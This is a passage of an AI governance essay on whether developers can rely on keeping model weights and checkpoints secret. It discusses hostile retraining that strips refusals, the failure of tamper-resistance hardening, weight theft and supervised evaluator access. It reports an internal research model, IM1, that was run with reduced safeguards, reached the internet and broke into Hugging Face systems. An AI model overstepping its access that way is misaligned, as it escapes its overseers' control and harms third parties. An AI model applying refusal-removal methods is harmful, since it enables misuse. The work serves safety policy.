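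Even if hardening worked perfectly, the developer in arrangement C would still have to keep the unhardened copy and the earlier checkpoints secret, so hardening makes more sense as an addition to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues combined the two and found that the added training stopped the model from using biological information supplied in the prompt, which filtering alone couldn't do. An attack that combined retraining with supplied text still defeated every model they tried. But if the unhardened copy of a filtered model leaked, an attacker would have to get the missing biological information from another source.

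### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can also try to find out whether its model is worth hiding at all. OpenAI did this by retraining gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might. It assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a large computing budget, and it used its own training system, which it considered the best in the field.

The results in biology were mixed. On a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, every model, including the retrained one, scored below 36.4%, the mark OpenAI uses to indicate danger. About a fifth of the 12 experts OpenAI tested would reach that mark. On a set of virology questions, though, all the models beat the average human score of 40%. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High, partly because it still struggled with complex laboratory problems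 and partly because it could only read text, which limits its use in a laboratory. In hacking, the retrained model performed about as well as o3, also below the High threshold.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its method, among them METR and SecureBio, two organisations that evaluate dangers from AI. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. This is a better review than most developers arrange, but OpenAI still set the threshold, did the retraining and decided the result.

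The claim passes the publication test because OpenAI assumed that an attacker would have the weights and would remove the refusals. Publishing the gpt-oss base model wouldn't in itself show that anyone could take the model past High. OpenAI could also publish the retrained copies without making the claim false, although it has sensibly kept them private. OpenAI didn't retrain and test the base model in the same way, which leaves a gap, but the base model is probably no better as a starting point because it lacks the reasoning and tool use added in later training.

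Such a claim gets weaker over time. OpenAI measured what its own methods could do in August 2025, and the weights will remain available while other people's methods improve. Someone might find a better way to retrain models, collect better data, or connect the model to tools that didn't exist at the time. A developer should therefore leave a margin below the threshold when it decides to release, and repeat the test as methods change so that other people at least get a warning.

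However, an attacker with those better methods would probably use them on a newer, more capable open model. OpenAI made a related argument at the time, that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger because other open models nearly matched even the retrained version in biology. This argument becomes more convincing as rivals release models, as Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 did while OpenAI was still testing. But if every developer uses it, each could show that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last release, and after ten releases the total increase could be large. The comparison with a fixed threshold is meant to prevent this.

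As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests before release. Without such reports, outsiders can't tell whether a model is harmless or only refuses harmful requests.

The test doesn't make a model safer. If the retrained copy crosses the threshold, the developer could filter the data and train again, which may cost many millions of dollars, or keep the weights private and rely on secrecy. The test is more useful if the developer runs it on a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, when there is still time to change the data.

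### Protections outside the model

Some protections work no matter which weights get out, because they make the harm more difficult to carry out. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone with a leaked base model and good instructions would still have to get an order past these checks. Once a hospital has installed the fix for a software flaw, an attacker can't exploit that flaw there, whatever model they have. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues count such measures as the last layer of defence in depth, after everything the developer does to the model and the product.

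These protections also have gaps. A DNA company that doesn't screen its orders can undo the work of those that do, and many organisations install software fixes months late or not at all. A developer can't close these gaps alone, because that depends on governments and thousands of other organisations. It can pay for some of the work and give defenders early access to its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It should also check that the protections match the danger, since screening DNA orders does nothing if the main risk is that the model helps someone make a chemical weapon.

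## The case for relying on secrecy, premise by premise

Filtering, hardening, worst-case testing and protections outside the model all leave gaps, so a developer with a dangerous checkpoint may have little besides secrecy to support some of its safety claims. The best argument for letting it rely on secrecy has five premises:

1. Some checkpoints would give serious help to people planning mass harm.
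2. No safeguard that survives exposure yet covers that harm in the most capable models.
3. The developer can keep the checkpoint secret for a known period.
4. That period is long enough for society to prepare.
5. Secrecy costs less than it saves.

The danger and the costs would be enough to justify keeping a file private, even without premises 3 and 4. But to tell people they are safe because the file is private, a developer also has to know how long the secret will last and what will protect them afterwards.

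### Whether any checkpoint is dangerous enough

The evidence is strongest for hacking, where Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra have already shown advanced ability. A checkpoint saved just before either model learned to refuse would probably have much of that ability.

The evidence in biology is less direct. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) compares scores on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The larger gpt-oss model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model at the time, and the best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

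Sceptics can fairly object that a test score doesn't show that a model would help anyone in a laboratory. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss fell short of the company's High threshold. A company that reports it can't rule out serious help is admitting that it doesn't know whether its model would provide it, and it could use the same reason to keep files secret forever.

The developer can reply that nobody can ethically run the decisive experiment, and that even a small chance of an epidemic justifies caution. This is a good reason to withhold a checkpoint while testing it. But the developer should then test it, including with the kind of hostile retraining that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss. Many checkpoints, especially those from early in pretraining, would turn out to be harmless, and the developer could stop guarding them.

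### Whether a better safeguard is available

Current hardening methods don't last. Data filtering works best for subjects that depend on rare, specialised text, and nobody has shown how to filter out hacking skill without losing ordinary programming skill. So for hacking, no safeguard inside the weights would survive a leak.

For pathogens, a critic could answer that the developer created the problem by training on the dangerous text. It may be too late to filter the current model's training data, but a company that never tried filtering can't claim it had no alternative. It could rely on secrecy for this model while it filters the data for the next one. If it trains the next one on the same text, it has a much weaker excuse for relying on secrecy again.

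The EU Code leaves developers some room to rely on secrecy. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most capable models, requires safeguards that hold up under attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A closed developer can therefore argue that its model's refusals don't need to survive retraining, because outsiders don't have the weights. That argument depends on the chapter's separate rules against theft.

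### How long the secret will last

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is fairly optimistic about guarding weights. He points out that almost nobody, even inside the company, needs direct access to the weights, since people can use and even fine-tune the model through a controlled interface. Developers could therefore limit what leaves the data centre and require several people to approve any transfer. The organisations that secure web traffic already protect private keys worth billions of dollars in a similar way.

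However, Brundage describes what companies could achieve, and he doesn't think they are close to stopping the best state attackers. Companies add security gradually because each measure slows their work, and some don't aim to stop those attackers. One of the main technologies he recommends, confidential computing, protects data while it is being used inside the chip, but it didn't yet work for the largest models when he wrote in 2025.

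It also matters who steals the checkpoint. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a thief might want to remove the safeguards, speed up its own AI research or sell the model to another government. He thinks a state would be unlikely to publish what it stole, because the developer could recognise the model and the theft would cause a diplomatic row. If he is right, "criminals can't use this model" might stay true for a long time after an intelligence agency steals it, although "nobody outside the company can use it" would be false immediately. But a hacker who favours open models might publish the weights on principle, and the agency could lose control of its copy.

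A developer should therefore say which attackers its claim covers. The European Commission's chapter asks companies to plan for insiders and for outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A leading intelligence agency could spend much more. A developer that meets this standard could reasonably claim that its checkpoints will stay secret from ordinary criminals.

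Secrecy also doesn't protect anyone from what the model does while the developer is running it, which can cause harm without anyone stealing a copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026. OpenAI investigated and named an internal research model, IM1, as the main cause. OpenAI had been running IM1 with reduced safeguards to test its hacking ability, and the model gained access to the internet.

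The weakest part of the premise is the word "known". The public record of thefts is too incomplete to calculate a yearly rate, and a rival's open-weight release could make the secret worthless within months. A developer can choose a review date and defend an estimate, but can't promise that the secret will last until then.

### Whether the delay is long enough to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner gave an influential account of how delay could help. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. Governments can keep track of the few companies with the largest clusters. But to keep everyone from being able to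 engineer smallpox with AI, they have to watch more people every year, which Toner expects to become both invasive and ineffective.

She proposes using the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen the buffer by withholding a checkpoint, which delays wide access to an ability, or by testing models early, which helps them recognise sooner that the ability is coming. Her examples of preparation include helping power and water companies improve their security, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks sooner.

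Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability at a given level of spread, and they expect limiting the spread to become less practical as more companies develop advanced AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the idea to release decisions by comparing the danger from a release with what society can absorb at the time. On this view, publishing a checkpoint could be reckless one year and acceptable two years later.

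Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several dangers could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that makes models the public already has much better at hacking. She is also less confident that adaptation would help if people lost control of an AI system, since societies have no experience of that. Some of her readers doubted that defenders could catch up at all, because so many buildings and water plants lack even basic protection. One answer is that those weaknesses have existed for years and few people exploit them, so the number of willing attackers may matter more than how capable they are.

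Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose proposal Toner was criticising, wanted to track advanced chips and lock down weights to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading. If they are right that society can't prepare, keeping a checkpoint secret for a limited time isn't enough. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was feasible partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. Copying a checkpoint requires no such hard-to-get material, so I wouldn't rely on one staying secret indefinitely.

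### Who loses time when a developer withholds a model

Commey raises a different problem, which is that secrecy may delay defenders more than attackers. A criminal group might steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one, while a small hospital waits for official access. Suppose each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is

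e^(−λt)

This is also how much publishing the model would raise the group's chance of having the ability by then. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication would add about 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. For amateurs who would never find a substitute on their own, it would add the full 100. Withholding the model could therefore still be right, but mainly because it stops amateurs.

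Model refusals can hinder defenders, as happened in the investigation at Hugging Face. Staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. The incident shows that a developer needs a fast way to give defenders a version that won't refuse, but this single case doesn't show that publishing a dangerous checkpoint would have helped overall.

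Giving selected defenders the model first helps only if they finish their protections before attackers get the ability and before any planned release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, and the developer plans to publish after τ years, Commey's assumptions give this chance of success:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If λ is again 0.95 and defenders need six months on average to finish repairs (μ = 2), keeping the checkpoint secret for six months gives them about a 52% chance of finishing in time. Keeping it secret indefinitely would raise this only to 68%, because attackers might find a substitute anyway. Keeping the six-month period but halving the average repair time to three months would raise it to 74%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a developer might protect people more by paying for faster repairs than by guarding the checkpoint for longer.

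Nobody has measured the real rates. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes reports of software flaws found with AI to the people who can fix them. It had begun receiving and ranking reports, but the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. A delay of several months is plausibly long enough to fix many important systems against hacking, but probably too short for vaccines and other medical defences. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, so some of that time has gone.

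Preparation also doesn't remove the need for other safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a "narrow window" to prepare while threats are still limited, but warns against treating preparation as a substitute for governing AI.

### What secrecy costs

Keeping a checkpoint secret has real drawbacks. They will usually look small if publishing the checkpoint could contribute to an epidemic, but many withheld checkpoints are much less dangerous than that.

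If a developer keeps checkpoints secret, outside researchers can't study how the model changes during training. They can study OLMo or K2-Horizon instead, which is good enough for many questions. But they can't find out, for example, when a particular closed model learned to deceive its users, or whether its refusal training merely hid an existing behaviour.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the developer's claims. A developer that says its base model is too dangerous to release might be right, or it might want to hide poor training data from competitors. Hall and colleagues argue that people need trustworthy institutions for technologies they can neither understand nor avoid, and security specialists built that trust partly by inviting criticism and publishing the results.

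Developers also have a financial interest in the answer. Commey notes that controlled access protects subscription income and keeps users dependent on the company, whether or not it makes anybody safer. A company may therefore restrict access more than society would want. It may also restrict access too little, publishing weights to undercut a competitor while other people bear the risk. So the developer's own judgment of whether secrecy does more good than harm isn't enough.

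Security slows research inside the company. When fewer employees can use a checkpoint, fewer can spot its problems. Brundage says staff object even to routine measures such as using a company phone. He argues that no developer could accept a measure that halved its speed while its competitors were only months behind. Restricting access to a few old checkpoints should slow research much less than restricting the models that everyone uses daily. Governments could also share the cost of security by funding tools for the whole industry.

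Better-guarded weights could also encourage countries to race. The winner's lead lasts longer if rivals can't easily steal its model, so losing is worse and both sides have more reason to try to get there first. This effect isn't established, and easy theft could be dangerous too, since a leader with a rival just behind it might cut short its safety tests. The argument also applies mainly to the most advanced models, because guarding last year's base model is unlikely to change how fast a country builds its next one.

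Secrecy is worth the loss to research when a checkpoint would greatly help people planning mass harm. If the checkpoint adds little to what anyone can already download, that loss could easily be greater than the benefit.

### Letting outsiders test without giving them the weights

A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving outside evaluators supervised access to versions without safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access lets them see some of the model's internal calculations and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and alter its internal workings much more freely.

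Charnock and colleagues count access to earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions as black-box access, because evaluators can use them while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The lowest level of access they recommend also gives evaluators at least 20 business days and lets them turn off the filters on prompts and answers. They interpret the EU Code as requiring roughly this much for the most capable models.

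Developers have given outside evaluators varying degrees of access. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified facilities.

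These arrangements also create some risk. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack, and someone who works for several companies might carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, detailed logs and only as much access as each test requires. They think companies could already offer grey-box access safely. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

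A government can learn from supervised testing how dangerous a checkpoint is, but the public may learn very little. A classified evaluation could find a serious problem that nobody outside government hears about. In one case, OpenAI assured the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, and METR had to take this on trust. The European Commission's chapter does more for evaluators who study a model after its launch. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, although it can take longer if publishing would materially increase the danger.

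Supervised access therefore answers much of the complaint that nobody can check the developer's claims. It is less useful to researchers who want to resume training from an old checkpoint, because few evaluation programmes offer enough time or computing power to do so.

### Deleting a checkpoint instead of hiding it

A developer can also make some secrets unnecessary by destroying the files. The table gives a rough guide to what it would lose.

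| Checkpoint | Why the developer needs it | When it could delete it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent saves from pretraining | To restart after a failure | Soon after training ends | Evidence of how the model learned |
| Base model | To make new finished versions | When it stops updating that model | The option of redoing later training without repeating pretraining |
| Unhardened copy | To correct mistakes in the hardening | After testing the hardened model | An easy way to fix or improve it |
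| Helpful-only version | To test dangerous abilities | After each round of tests, if it can make another | Some time and computing |
| Finished model | To serve customers | After retiring it | The ability to study or restore it |

The frequent saves are the easiest to give up. The K2 Team deleted most of its own to free storage. A developer could keep a few of scientific interest and destroy the rest once it has checked that nobody needs them to investigate a fault. A helpful-only version is also fairly easy to replace, because the developer can retrain the finished model not to refuse.

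Deleting a base model is a harder decision. If a developer later discovered a backdoor, it might want the base model to learn when the backdoor appeared, or to rebuild the finished model without it. Exactly repeatable training, like Gensyn's, would reduce the loss, since the developer could recreate a deleted checkpoint from the original data and code. Repeating the training of a frontier model would be very expensive, but the expense would also stop most thieves who stole only the data and code.

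Some developers have good reasons to preserve finished models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released or used significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that retiring models can limit research, upset users who value a particular model, and possibly harm the models themselves. Anthropic retired Opus 3 under this policy in January 2026. The promise doesn't cover checkpoints that were never deployed, so Anthropic could delete most intermediate checkpoints without breaking it.

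Storing weights is cheap, and Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* attributes the need to retire models to the cost of keeping them available for people to use. Keeping dangerous weights secure for decades is harder than storing them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* suggests that another organisation should take over the weights if the company fails, and hold them until it is safe to release them. Any developer that preserves a dangerous checkpoint needs a similar arrangement, since a bankrupt company may have no security team left.

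Deletion has to include the backups, and it doesn't remove copies that someone has already stolen. The EU rules give companies a practical reason to delete weights properly, because the duty to protect a model's weights ends only when the company publishes or "securely" deletes them.

### When relying on secrecy is defensible

The weaknesses in the argument suggest six conditions for a safety claim that depends on a secret checkpoint.

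The developer should state the dependence openly. It might write, "Our claim that criminals can't use this model for major cyberattacks would be false if its base model leaked before June 2027." A confidential note to a regulator is useful too, but it doesn't let customers decide how much to trust the claim.

The claim also needs a time limit justified by defenders' progress. Commey suggests tying defenders' head start to results such as tested repairs, protected systems and help for organisations that can't install the repairs themselves. The claim expires before the time limit if a comparable open-weight model appears sooner.

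The developer should keep few copies and know where each one is. A good start is to list every device that holds one, as the EU Code requires. The developer should then delete the copies it can't justify and reduce the number of people who can access the rest.

The developer should also have a realistic chance of detecting a loss. Alarms can catch a large transfer, and Banerjee suggests training the model to respond recognisably to a secret phrase, so that the developer can identify it if someone publishes it or sells access. The phrase would not help detect a thief who runs the model privately.

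Before making the claim, the developer should decide who will withdraw it after a leak, which hospitals, software makers or DNA companies to warn, and how to give defenders quick access to the same abilities. The European Commission's chapter gives a company five days to report the theft of a model's weights to the AI Office, but defenders may need a warning sooner. Fireworks needed about a month to learn what its attackers had taken, so the developer should also plan for a suspected leak.

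Finally, the case for secrecy requires that no better safeguard is practical. The developer should explain why it couldn't filter the data, separate the dangerous knowledge or show by testing that the checkpoint is harmless. It should give a new explanation for each model, because a safeguard that was once impossible may have become practical.

### Verdicts on the three arrangements

A developer that keeps all its weights private (arrangement A) can defensibly rely on secrecy for a limited time. The case is strongest for hacking, because the danger is well established, filtering doesn't yet work and defenders can use the delay to repair software. The developer should claim that secrecy protects only against attackers it can realistically stop, which excludes the most capable states. It can also delete most of its earlier checkpoints, though it has to keep the weights that run its product.

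None of the main developers' public policies includes separate security rules for earlier checkpoints or lists the claims that would fail if one leaked. Developers could add both quickly without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The case for relying on secrecy is weaker for pathogens, since the preparations may take years. A developer that relies on secrecy for one model should be filtering the training data for its successor.

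Relying on secrecy isn't defensible in arrangement B, where the developer publishes the finished model and withholds the base model. If the finished model contains dangerous knowledge, people can remove its refusals without the base model, so the developer shouldn't have published it. If hostile retraining shows that the finished model isn't dangerous, the developer can run the same test on the base model and then rely on the results instead of secrecy. It may still withhold the base model for commercial reasons or as a small extra precaution, but it shouldn't count this as an important part of its safety case. If both models pass, publishing the base model would help researchers and probably add little danger.

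In arrangement C, where the developer publishes a hardened model and withholds the unhardened copy, the claim fails today because the hardening doesn't last, and better secrecy can't fix that. If hardening becomes reliable, the developer could defensibly keep the unhardened copy secret for a short time after release, while outside testers look for mistakes. It should then delete that copy and every earlier checkpoint that would give the same dangerous help. Arrangement C would then have an advantage over A, because the developer could end up with no dangerous file to guard. If it instead kept the unhardened copy to build future models, it would have to meet all six conditions for as long as the file existed.
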